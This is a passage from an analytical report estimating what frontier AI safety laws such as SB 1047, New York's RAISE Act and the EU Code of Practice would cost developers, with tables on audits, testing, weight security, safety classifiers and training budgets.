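| Safeguards | yes | no | yes |
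| Cybersecurity | yes | no | yes |
| Copyright | summary of protected training data | no | copyright policy and training-data summary |
| Incident reports | no | no | yes |
| Model Report to the AI Office | no | no | yes, with updates |
| Registration in an EU database | yes | no | no |

Dropping the quality management system made the rules cheaper, but the Framework that replaced it also takes staff time, and the incident reports and Model Reports are new requirements. This work is mostly documents and procedures, so a few extra full-time staff could probably handle it, and their cost falls within the study's margin of error.

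CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the Code's safety chapter as the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models. The cost of security depends on how good a company's security already is and which attackers it has to stop. The 2023 estimate leaves out this cost, although Article 28b already required appropriate cybersecurity. Security is the most open-ended duty, so the estimate isn't really an upper bound.

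Leaving out safeguards is easier to defend, because developers had their own reasons to build them. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, a later paper by University of Oxford researchers, provides some evidence of this. It matches passages from the safety frameworks and model documentation of more than a dozen companies to measures in a draft of the Code. The researchers stressed that a match did not indicate legal compliance. The published descriptions also don't show how many more people a company would need to meet the Code's standard.

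The copyright requirements involve writing a policy and summarising the training data, which takes some legal and technical work. If the policy led a developer to license material it would otherwise have used for free, the licences could cost far more than that work.

The study also leaves out the cost of delay, which its own assumptions make large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model would earn €50 million a month and that a failed evaluation postpones its release by three months. With a 90 percent chance of failing, the expected delay is 2.7 months and the postponed revenue is €135 million, almost a hundred times the €1.41 million for compliance, though the developer might earn most of it later. A company that believed in a 90 percent failure rate would worry far more about the release date than about the evaluator's fee, although delay counts towards V and not the direct cost.

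### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Few newer estimates cover a whole law's cost to frontier developers, and there seems to be no independent estimate for the final Code of Practice or for SB 53. DeepLearning.AI's *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that EU officials said following the Code might lower administrative costs, but it gives no figure.

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a paper on how companies might exploit gaps in the AI Act, repeats widely circulated estimates that the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add as much as 17 percent to development costs. Both figures concern AI products in general. Seventeen percent of the €1.99 billion investment at 10^26 FLOP would be €339 million, about 240 times The Future Society's estimate.

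New York's RAISE Act does have an estimate. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading language models to read the bill and estimate the hours a frontier developer would need to comply, much as in the earlier test with the federal reporting rule. The answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At 2,000 working hours a year, the first year would take 0.5 to 1.4 FTE. That would cost about $158,000 to $416,000 at the consultant's rate of $148 an hour, or about $423,000 to $1.1 million at $395 an hour.

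Rinehart saw the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law would be. The range could equally come from the method, which has the same weakness here as in the earlier test.

The Future Society study's staffing inputs at 10^26 FLOP add up to about 2.9 FTE-years per model (5 × 5.33 ÷ 12 for internal evaluation, plus 1.5 × 3 ÷ 12 × 1.9 for support), or roughly 5,900 hours. That is twice the highest RAISE figure, although the RAISE estimate was meant to cover a whole law.

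The *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, an anonymous and unverified document produced with Claude, suggests why. It breaks its estimate down by duty, and its totals are close to the top of Rinehart's ranges, though it doesn't mention him.

| Work | Hours in the first year | Hours in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 |
| Records, including test procedures | 200–300 | 100–150 |
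| Publication and copies for the state | 150–200 | 60–80 |
| Yearly outside audit | 300–400 | 200–280 |
| Incident reports | 100–150 | 50–80 |
| Whistleblower protection | 200–250 | 60–80 |
| Legal and compliance systems | 400–500 | 200–250 |
| Duties before training | 150–200 | 50–75 |
| Sum of the rows | 1,900–2,600 | 800–1,115 |
| Total given in the document | 2,100–2,800 | 1,200–1,600 |

The rows do not add up to the totals. They differ by 200 hours in the first year, and in later years the totals are 43 to 50 percent too high. The breakdown omits running safety tests, building safeguards and improving security, and it includes the developer's own time on audits but not the auditor's fee. The hours therefore cover paperwork and legal work. They might be about right for that, but they are little help in estimating what the whole law would cost a company that had never tested its models.

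The RAISE Act has also changed since then, as lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53. According to *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, the amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. They also removed the section on whistleblowers, which lowers the first-year total by 200 to 250 hours, to between 1,700 and 2,350. According to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, companies that only use or build on other developers' models are not frontier developers under the amended act. Rinehart had objected that the bill extended to models built on top of covered ones.

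New York's law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that charges fees to developers, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. California dropped a similar provision in August 2024. Estimates based on hours of work leave out these fees. If the office cost $5 million a year, a hypothetical figure, and five developers split that equally, each would pay $1 million, more than twice the highest estimate of first-year paperwork at $148 an hour.

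*The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) uses a similar method for AB 1018, the Californian bill on automated decisions. Estimates from four language models ranged from $2 million to $6 million per firm over ten years. Taking the lowest and highest RAISE answers for every year gives 3,590 to 17,210 hours over the same period, or about $0.5 million to $2.5 million at $148 an hour. The hourly rates may differ, but a company that trains frontier models presumably has at least as much to do as an ordinary business that uses software to make decisions about people. The comparison is therefore another reason to think that the RAISE figure leaves out most of the technical work.

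*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (O'Keefe and Frazier, 2026) uses a distinction from regulatory economics between administrative costs, such as paperwork, and substantive costs, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. The RAISE estimates consist almost entirely of administrative costs. The Future Society's estimate also includes testing, but not changes to the model or its security.

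Substantive costs can be very large in other industries. One of O'Keefe and Frazier's examples is nuclear power, where quality requirements account for an estimated 23 percent of the cost of a plant's concrete and 41 percent of the cost of its steel. None of their cost examples comes from a frontier AI law, and the nuclear comparison is loose because SB 1047 and the EU rules let developers choose most of their own methods, while nuclear plants have to buy components that meet prescribed standards. But it shows that changing a product to comply with a rule can cost far more than the paperwork.

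The two scholars, who say they are generally on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation, expect AI to make much of this work cheaper by running safety evaluations, attacking other models to find weaknesses, drafting transparency reports and tracking changes in the law. They propose that some rules take effect only once automation has brought the cost of compliance below a set level. This would mostly help smaller developers, because a fixed cost takes up a larger share of their budgets.

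In The Future Society's estimate, the developer's own staff account for about €840,000 of the €1.41 million total at 10^26 FLOP. If AI systems did half of the staff's work at negligible cost, the total would fall to about €0.99 million. O'Keefe and Frazier think some tasks will resist automation, so they do not share the law professor Paul Ohm's expectation that compliance costs will fall almost to zero. For instance, an AI agent cannot physically guard a data centre, and the 2023 estimate left out security.

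## Estimating the cost of SB 1047 duty by duty

None of the published estimates covers SB 1047 itself, but since 2025 evaluators and developers have released enough prices and staffing figures to estimate its cost duty by duty. The totals below are this report's own calculations. They cover the first year under the bill's final text for a developer that trains one covered model a year.

The estimate compares three developers:

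- One has a mature framework, which it has published and applied to earlier launches, as Anthropic had by July 2024.
- One has a partial framework. It has signed the Seoul pledges or drafted a plan, but runs only about half the tests it needs.
- One starts from nothing.

Staff costs are based on two salaries from The Future Society's 2023 study, about $460,000 a year for a research scientist and $220,000 for legal or operations staff. The low estimate uses these salaries alone, while the high estimate doubles them to allow for overheads, benefits and company shares. Leading researchers can earn far more, so the last part of the estimate tests higher values for their time.

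### Prices from 2025 and 2026

The most useful cost estimates come from *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which sorts audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. A first-level audit takes several weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit costs around $1 million or more. The two deepest levels, which give auditors continuous access to the company, could cost several million dollars a year. The paper gives these estimates with "very high uncertainty".

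SB 1047's audit probably falls nearer the second level, because its main purpose was to find gaps between a developer's documents and its practice. The auditor had to assess the developer's compliance and internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge had real authority. Second-level auditors can find such gaps because they gather direct evidence over months, while first-level auditors cannot because they take the company's statements largely at face value.

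The best single figure for the audit fee is therefore about $1 million, twice the $500,000 ceiling in the bet that Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* relied on. The audit could still have cost less, because second-level auditors also repeat some of the company's tests on its models, and California's rules for auditors might not have required that. The estimate uses $300,000 in the low case and $3 million in the high case.

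METR's recent work with Anthropic gives a rough check on these prices. Three METR contributors wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) using only Anthropic's internal report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". If each spent ten days on it, the work would cost $90,000 at the $3,000 a day that The Future Society assumed for outside experts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes a team working in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Six people working 240 days a year at the same rate would cost $4.3 million, which fits the price of the deepest audits. METR is a non-profit and may charge very different rates.

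Evaluators also need computing power. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face hack used $400,000 worth of tokens, the units of text by which developers bill for their models. OpenAI paid for the tokens. Reconstructing an incident is different from testing a new model for dangerous abilities, and the sum may reflect customer prices, whereas a developer testing its own model pays only what it costs to run. The estimate uses $400,000 as the low figure for test compute and $2 million as the high one.

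Human testers are another expense. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past Anthropic's filters against weapons misuse. At the consultant's rate of $148 an hour that Rinehart used, 1,700 hours would cost $251,600.

These sums are small beside what a large developer already spends on safety. *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 6 percent estimate for the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. If a developer spent $500 million a year on research compute, 6 percent would be $30 million, or 15 times the high figure for test compute. The 6 percent includes safety research that no law requires, and a single week may not be typical. The measurement comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier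 labs*, which proposes ways to track AI development from outside. Compute is easier to compare between companies than headcount because people often split their time between safety and other work.

### Staff and purchases for each duty

The next table estimates the cost of each duty for a developer starting from nothing. "T" means one year of a technical employee's time, and "L" means one year of a legal or operations employee's time. The staffing figures are assumptions. The costs of securing the model weights and running safeguards after release are covered later, because either could exceed everything in the table.

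| Duty | Low case | High case | Low cost ($ thousand) | High cost ($ thousand) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security protocol | 0.25 T, 0.25 L | 2 T, 2 L | 170 | 2,720 |
| Testing: staff | 1 T, 0.5 L | 7.5 T, 1.5 L | 570 | 7,560 |
| Testing: compute | one METR inquiry | five METR inquiries | 400 | 2,000 |
| Testing: outside testers | 1,700 hours at $148 | 5,100 hours at $395 | 252 | 2,015 |
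| Annual outside audit | $300,000 fee, 0.2 L | $3 million fee, 0.5 T, 1 L | 344 | 3,900 |
| Incident reporting | 0.1 T, 0.1 L | 1 T, 1 L | 68 | 1,360 |
| Compliance statements | 0.2 L | 0.5 T, 0.5 L | 44 | 680 |
| Outside legal review | 500 hours at $395 | 2,000 hours at $1,000 | 198 | 2,000 |
| Shutdown capability | 0.25 T | 2.5 T | 115 | 2,300 |
| Attribution and test records | 0.25 T | 2 T | 115 | 1,840 |
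| Whistleblower process | 0.1 L | 1 L | 22 | 440 |
| **Total** | **3.2 staff-years plus purchases** | **23 staff-years plus purchases** | **2,298** | **26,815** |

For the protocol, the low case is two people working for three months from a free template such as METR's. The high case is eight people, including the senior staff in charge of compliance, working for six months. Even the low case, at about 1,000 hours, is higher than the 400 to 600 hours that the anonymous breakdown for New York's RAISE Act allowed for a similar document.

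Testing is the largest item. SB 1047 named three specific kinds of critical harm: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes committed by a model acting with little human oversight. The low case assigns one technical employee to each kind of harm for four months, and the high case assigns five to each for six months. Both cases include outside testers because the protocol's testing procedure had to take safeguards into account where appropriate, and a developer can only do that by having people try to defeat the safeguards.

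The 72-hour deadline for incident reports ran through weekends. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Large developers already run on-call schedules like this for outages and intrusions, so the bill would mostly have added the work of deciding which events counted and writing the reports. Anthropic asked legislators in July 2024 for 15 days instead of 72 hours, which would have let ordinary office staff do most of that work.

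The low case allows only 400 hours for the compliance statement. A cautious signing officer would want technical staff to go through the evidence first, so the high case allows 2,000 hours, well above the 1,140 hours in the highest estimate Rinehart got from a language model for the proposed federal reports. For outside lawyers, the low case uses $395 an hour, the highest rate in Rinehart's article, and the high case assumes $1,000 an hour for a large firm.

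A developer can already switch off its own servers. The harder part of a shutdown is finding every copy and modified version it controls and planning for customers who depend on them, since the bill required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This might take one engineer three months at a company with a single product, but it could take five engineers half a year at a company that has built the model into dozens of services. Attribution also gets harder with more products. The bill also required developers to keep test records for as long as the model was available plus five years.

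The number of people affects the total more than their pay does. Doubling pay in the low case raises the total only from $2.3 million to $3.4 million, and halving pay in the high case still leaves a total of $17.9 million. The testing team is the best place to start disputing the estimate, because testing accounts for 53 percent of the low total and 43 percent of the high one.

### The three cases

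For the developer with a mature framework, the earlier table counts none of the testing it already did as new work, half of the work on the protocol, attribution and test records, and all of the work on the other duties. For the developer with a partial framework, the new share of each duty is halfway between that share and 100%.

| | Mature framework | Partial framework | Starting from nothing |
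|---|---|---|---|
| New share of testing | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| New share of protocol, attribution and records | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| New share of all other duties | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Extra staff-years | 1.3–11 | 2.3–17 | 3.2–23 |
| **First-year cost** | **$0.9–13.0 million** | **$1.6–19.9 million** | **$2.3–26.8 million** |

The ranges are wide because the high figures are based on an expensive reading of every duty at once, which is unlikely. The geometric mean, the square root of the product of the low and high figures, is a more sensible middle value for ranges like these. It is about $3.5 million for the mature developer, $5.7 million for the partial one and $7.8 million for the one starting from nothing.

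If the mature developer had done only half the tests its framework promised, paying for the other half would add $0.6 million to $5.8 million.

Its largest single expense is the audit, which makes up 37 percent of the low total and 30 percent of the high one. Hiring outside assessors is becoming ordinary practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving a METR team employee-like access and working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Leading developers have also agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model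 safety’* (2026).

If these arrangements fully replaced the Californian audit, the mature developer's cost would fall to between $0.6 million and $9.1 million. They would probably replace only part of it, because the new evaluators mainly study models and risks, while SB 1047's auditor would have had to check compliance with the law.

Later years would cost only slightly less, because the developer must test each new model. If the developer starting from nothing spends a quarter as much on its protocol in the second year, a fifth as much on shutdown and half as much on outside lawyers, its total falls by 14 to 18 percent, to between $2.0 million and $21.9 million. A second covered model in the same year would add between $1.3 million and $12.3 million for testing and another opening statement.

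### Protecting the weights

SB 1047 would have required security suited to a model's risks before training began, so a developer would have had to rely on a forecast of how dangerous the model would be. A cautious developer would have prepared for the more dangerous end of that forecast.

Even without a law, developers have a strong interest in protecting their weights, because a thief could run the finished model without paying to train it. If a theft would cost a developer $1 billion, and 50 extra security staff would cut the yearly chance of one from 10 to 5 percent, the team would save an expected $50 million a year. It would cost $46 million at the high staff rate of $920,000 each, so the developer would hire it without being required to. If a theft would cost the developer only $100 million, the same team would save $5 million and the developer would not hire it. These numbers are all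 invented, but they illustrate that the bill would have added cost at developers whose own losses from a theft would be much smaller than the harm a thief could do to others.

The evidence that companies kept their earlier promises on weight security least well suggests that some of this spending would have been new even at large developers. The estimate assumes that the mature developer needs two more security staff in the low case and 50 in the high case. The partial developer needs five to 50. The developer starting from nothing needs ten to 20, because it is smaller and has fewer systems to defend. At the low and high staff rates, this gives the following sums:

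- mature framework: $0.9 million to $46 million
- partial framework: $2.3 million to $46 million
- starting from nothing: $4.6 million to $18.4 million

These sums leave out new equipment and the time researchers lose when access to the weights is tightened. Fifty extra people would be a response to state-backed attackers. The bill did name such attackers, but it did not require developers to defeat all of them, so the top of the range rests on a pessimistic reading of "reasonable".

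The bill also listed factors for a court to consider in judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, none of them conclusive. They included the quality of the protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of comparably powerful models. The comparison with other developers would have kept the cost of the standard close to what the industry already spent, at least at first. It could also have pushed spending up over time, because each improvement by one company would have made the others look worse.

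### Running safeguards on a deployed model

Most of SB 1047's duties cost roughly the same whether a model has a thousand users or a hundred million, but the cost of filters that check every conversation grows with use.

Anthropic's filters are the best-documented example. They are classifiers, smaller models that read a user's request and the main model's answer and block those that would help someone build a weapon. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

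Cunningham and colleagues then greatly reduced the compute the filters need. They began with a single classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it. That caught more attacks but used about 50 percent more compute than the first version. They next put a small classifier in front, which checked all traffic and passed about a tenth of it to the larger one. Finally, they replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model has already produced while writing its answer. The finished system needed a fortieth of the compute of the single classifier and flagged 0.05 percent of production traffic.

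Together, the two papers imply an added cost of about 0.9 percent (23.7 × 1.5 ÷ 40), though this is approximate because the filters guarded different models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives a higher figure from actual operation in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that the bioweapon classifiers account for close to 5 percent of the total cost of running some models.

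The filters' cost in dollars is a developer's revenue times the fraction spent on running models times the filters' share of that spending. The table assumes that a developer spends 40 percent of its revenue on running models. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and the last column uses four times that amount.

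| Filters' cost as a share of running the model | Revenue of $100 million | Revenue of $1 billion | Revenue of $67.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23.7% (2025 version) | $9.5 million | $95 million | $6.4 billion |
| 5% (Amodei's figure) | $2 million | $20 million | $1.3 billion |
| 0.9% (2026 version) | $0.4 million | $3.6 million | $0.24 billion |

At Anthropic's size, even the cheapest filters cost far more than all the protocols, audits and statements in the first table. But the cost rises and falls with revenue. At 5 percent, it is 2 percent of revenue for a company of any size, so a start-up with few customers would pay little.

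Little of this spending would have been due to SB 1047. Anthropic introduced the classifiers in mid-2025, when its tests suggested that its models might soon give real help to someone making a bioweapon, and no California law required them. The bill would have required "appropriate safeguards", which might not have included a filter on every conversation when it was voted on in August 2024. But once any developer ran such filters, a rival with an equally capable model and no filters would have found it harder to show reasonable care.

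The incremental cost would therefore have fallen mainly on the rivals. Amodei wrote that some other companies, but not all, had classifiers, and he worried that companies might remove them to save money. A law that made competitors pay for classifiers too would be an advantage to a company already paying for them. That advantage belongs in V, not in the direct cost.

A developer without filters would also have to build them. The 2026 paper lists 29 authors. If they spent an average of three months each on the project, it took 7.25 staff-years, which would cost $3.3 million to $6.7 million. A later developer could copy the published method and spend less.

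Wrongly refused requests also cost money. If every blocked conversation lost its share of revenue, a company with $1 billion in revenue would lose $3.8 million a year at a refusal rate of 0.38 percent and $0.5 million at 0.05 percent. The actual loss could be lower, because some of those refusals are correct and many users rephrase the request, or higher, because a chemist whose ordinary questions keep getting blocked might cancel the subscription. These are lost sales rather than spending, so they also count towards V.

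The next table adds the cost of security and safeguards to the first-year totals. It assumes the mature developer already has filters or would have added them anyway. For the other two developers, the low case assumes the model is not yet dangerous enough to need filters. The high case includes $6.7 million to build filters and 5 percent of the cost of running the model, assuming revenue of $1 billion for the partial developer and $100 million for the one starting from nothing.

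| $ million | Mature framework | Partial framework | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duties in the first table | 0.9–13.0 | 1.6–19.9 | 2.3–26.8 |
| Extra security | 0.9–46.0 | 2.3–46.0 | 4.6–18.4 |
| Extra safeguards | 0 | 0–26.7 | 0–8.7 |
| **Total** | **1.9–59.0** | **3.9–92.6** | **6.9–53.9** |

The partial developer has the highest upper figure because it combines a large business with gaps in its protection. Security accounts for about half of that figure. If the bill would have required only five extra security staff at this company, at the high rate, the security cost would fall from $46 million to $4.6 million and the total would be $51.2 million.

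### When researchers' time is worth more than their pay

When a developer moves an employee to compliance work, it may lose more than that person's salary. Few people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and a company cannot always hire one at a month's notice. If a leading researcher spends three months on compliance, the developer loses the work that researcher would otherwise have done.

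The opportunity cost of a researcher's time rises with the company's revenue, so it is highest at the companies that can most easily afford it. If a researcher's work in a year raises revenue by 0.01%, that work is worth $6.7 million at Anthropic's 2026 revenue, almost 15 times the researcher's $460,000 salary. At a company with revenue of $1 billion, it is worth $100,000, less than the salary.

The next table applies a pay multiplier to all technical staff time in the first table of duties, leaving out security and safeguards. Each new total is the original total plus the cost of technical staff times one less than the multiplier. For the developer starting from nothing, the high case totals $26.8 million, including $14.7 million for 16 technical staff-years. At five times pay, the total becomes $26.8 million + 4 × $14.7 million, or about $85.7 million.

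| Value of technical staff time | Mature framework | Partial framework | Starting from nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to pay | $0.9–13.0 million | $1.6–19.9 million | $2.3–26.8 million |
| Three times pay | $1.5–24.9 million | $2.7–40.6 million | $4.0–56.3 million |
| Five times pay | $2.0–36.9 million | $3.9–61.3 million | $5.7–85.7 million |

Five times pay is too high a value for everyone's time, because much of the technical work is running established tests, keeping logs and finding copies of a model, which ordinary engineers can do. If leading researchers did a quarter of the technical work, and their time was valued at five times pay and the other engineers' at pay, the average would be twice pay. The high total would then be $18.9 million for the mature developer and $41.5 million for the one starting from nothing.

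Executives' time should be counted separately, because a company cannot hire a second chief executive to write its protocol. In the earlier example, five senior people giving a quarter of their time for six months came to 0.6 of a staff-year. If their time is worth an assumed $10 million a year each, drafting the protocol would cost about $6 million, more than twice the table's high figure for the whole protocol. A mature developer's executives have already spent most of that time, whereas a newcomer's would have to spend it while trying to finish their first large model. Copying a published framework would save the newcomer some of that time, but its executives would still have to decide which risks should stop a release.

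## What frontier training costs and what share compliance would take

The middle estimate of SB 1047's first-year cost for a developer starting from nothing was $7.8 million, excluding security and safeguards. That is 7.8 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run, but less than a thousandth of what Anthropic spends on research compute in a year.

### Five budgets

At least five sums can serve as the denominator:

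- **Cloud-price training cost** is the number of chip-hours in the final training run multiplied by a market rental price. SB 1047's $100 million threshold used this measure.
- **Amortised training cost** is the value that the hardware loses during the final run, plus energy.
- **Hardware purchase cost** is the price of the whole cluster.
- **Research compute** is everything a company spends in a year on compute for developing models, including experiments, failed runs and models it never releases.
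- **Company spending** is a year's total operating expenses, including staff pay and the cost of serving customers.

Amortised cost is the hardest of these to calculate. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, a study from Stanford University and the research institute Epoch AI, assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer chips improve. At that rate, a chip is worth 72 percent of its price after a year. The hardware part of a run's cost is then roughly

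V × (h ÷ 8,760) × 0.322,

where V is the value of the cluster when training starts, h is the length of the run in hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The 0.322 is the rate at which the hardware loses value per year.

In a hypothetical example, a developer pays $800 million for a cluster and immediately trains a model on it for 90 days. The run uses up about $64 million of the hardware's value, but would have used up about $46 million if the cluster had been a year old when training started. The developer still owns the chips afterwards and can train other models on them, so the purchase price can be more than ten times the amortised cost.

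### GPT-4 at each price

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, is the best model for comparing these measures because several researchers have estimated its cost. Cottier and colleagues put its amortised cost at $40 million and the purchase price of its hardware at $800 million. Across the models they studied, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice the amortised cost, which suggests about $80 million for GPT-4. They expected cloud prices to overstate what developers pay, because most own their chips or have private rental agreements.

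Developing a model also takes compute for experiments and failed attempts. Cottier and colleagues estimated that total development compute is 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run. For the four models they studied in depth, pay for research staff, including company shares, made up 29 to 49 percent of the full development cost. Applied to GPT-4's $40 million final run, these ranges give a development cost between $68 million ($40 million × 1.2 ÷ 0.71) and $314 million ($40 million × 4 ÷ 0.51).

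The Future Society estimated that complying with the EU's draft rules would cost about €1.03 million for GPT-4, or $1.1 million at the study's implied exchange rate of €0.92 to the dollar. The table shows that sum as a share of each measure of training cost.

| Measure of GPT-4's cost | Sum | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Amortised cost of the final run | $40 million | 2.8% |
| Cloud price of the final run | about $80 million | 1.4% |
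| Amortised compute for the whole development | $48–160 million | 0.7–2.3% |
| Whole development, including research staff | $68–314 million | 0.4–1.6% |
| Hardware purchase, The Future Society's estimate | $449 million | 0.25% |
| Hardware purchase, Cottier and colleagues' estimate | $800 million | 0.14% |

A given compliance cost is 20 times as large a share of the smallest training budget as of the largest. The two hardware estimates also differ by almost a factor of two, so people who agree on the measure can still get quite different shares.

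The Future Society preferred the purchase price partly because it saw a general-purpose model as an asset that a company can reuse in many products. It also argued that capital is the main constraint, which is true of a company that has to buy its own cluster but less so now that large developers rent so much of their compute. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in spending, mostly for compute and infrastructure. When a developer rents, someone else pays the purchase price, so dividing compliance costs by that price understates the developer's compliance share.

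### The final run as a share of research compute

Developers spend most of their research compute budgets on work other than final training runs. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. About $480 million of that, or 9.6 percent, went to final runs for released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

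The other two companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, are smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their compute spending when they listed on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange in January 2026. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, of which about $32 million (22.6 percent) went to final runs. Z.ai spent $216 million, of which about $27 million (12.3 percent) went to final runs. Denain and Wu matched each company's spending to the models it released one quarter later, because developers pay for compute months before a release.

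These shares are rough. The video model Hailuo 02, whose estimated cost ranges from $5 million to $51 million, accounts for about 40 percent of MiniMax's final-run total. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would fall to about 12 percent. Denain and Wu had expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip experiments. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not.

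Dividing 1 by these shares gives research compute of 4.4 to 10.4 times the cost of the final runs, well above the 1.2 to 4 times that Cottier and colleagues used. The higher multiples include research that isn't tied to a particular model, so they are better for judging what a company can afford than for estimating the cost of one model.

Reporting only the final run can make a model look very cheap. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of a stronger model whose outputs helped train V3. If a $6 million run were 9.6 to 22.6 percent of the research compute behind it, that compute would cost $27 million to $62 million.

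Casper and colleagues recommend counting everything a developer spends on a project except work done only to reduce risks to society, so that a rule does not discourage safety work. Excluding safety work changes the shares below only slightly. If it takes up 6 percent of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for one week in July 2026, excluding it multiplies every share of that budget by 1.06.

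### What developers spent in 2025 and 2026

Cottier and colleagues found that the amortised cost of the largest training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, and projected a $1 billion run by the start of 2027. Growth has since been slower. Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, when the most expensive run had cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. GPT-4 cost $40 million in 2023 dollars, so that run cost roughly $400 million. This is growth by a factor of about 2.0 a year over 40 months. At 2.4 a year, the most expensive run would have cost about $740 million.

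Total compute budgets have grown faster than that. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of that growth comes from serving customers, but Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of Anthropic's compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and less than a third to serving customers.

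EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts that expense at $8.945 billion for those six months, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. Most of it went to research compute, so Anthropic spent at least about $4.5 billion on research compute in half a year. For all of 2025, Epoch AI estimated, partly from the company's own projections, that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion.

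OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). According to Epoch AI, its president testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount. The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that the company expects to burn another $40 billion in cash in 2027.

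| Company and period | Research compute | All compute | Operating expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | – | – |
| OpenAI, 2025 | – | about $17 billion | $34 billion |
| OpenAI, 2026 | – | $50 billion, planned | – |
| Anthropic, 2023 | – | $0.4 billion | – |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | – | $9.7 billion |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | at least $4.5 billion | $8.9 billion | $17.0 billion |
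| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | – | nearly $10 billion | $17.5 billion |
| MiniMax, one year to September 2025 | $0.14 billion | – | – |
| Z.ai, one year to June 2025 | $0.22 billion | – | – |

Anthropic's first-half operating expenses were $16.979 billion, the sum of its $16.286 billion in revenue and its $693 million operating loss. Net losses would be a poor denominator because they include changes in the value of financial instruments. Anthropic's net loss for those six months was $80.7 billion, of which $72.4 billion came from such changes. Zitron (2026), in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, reported that OpenAI lost $38.5 billion in 2025, more than it spent.

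### What cheaper compute does to the threshold

Denain and Wu's formula shows how SB 1047's compute and dollar conditions relate:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. One estimate for Nvidia's H800 chip assumes a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, utilisation of 0.15 to 0.35 in the main phase of training, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per hour. On those assumptions, a run of 10^26 operations costs between $120 million and $560 million. Taking the geometric mean of each range gives about $260 million, or $2.60 per 10^18 operations. GPT-4, trained on older chips, cost about $80 million for 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or $3.80 per 10^18.

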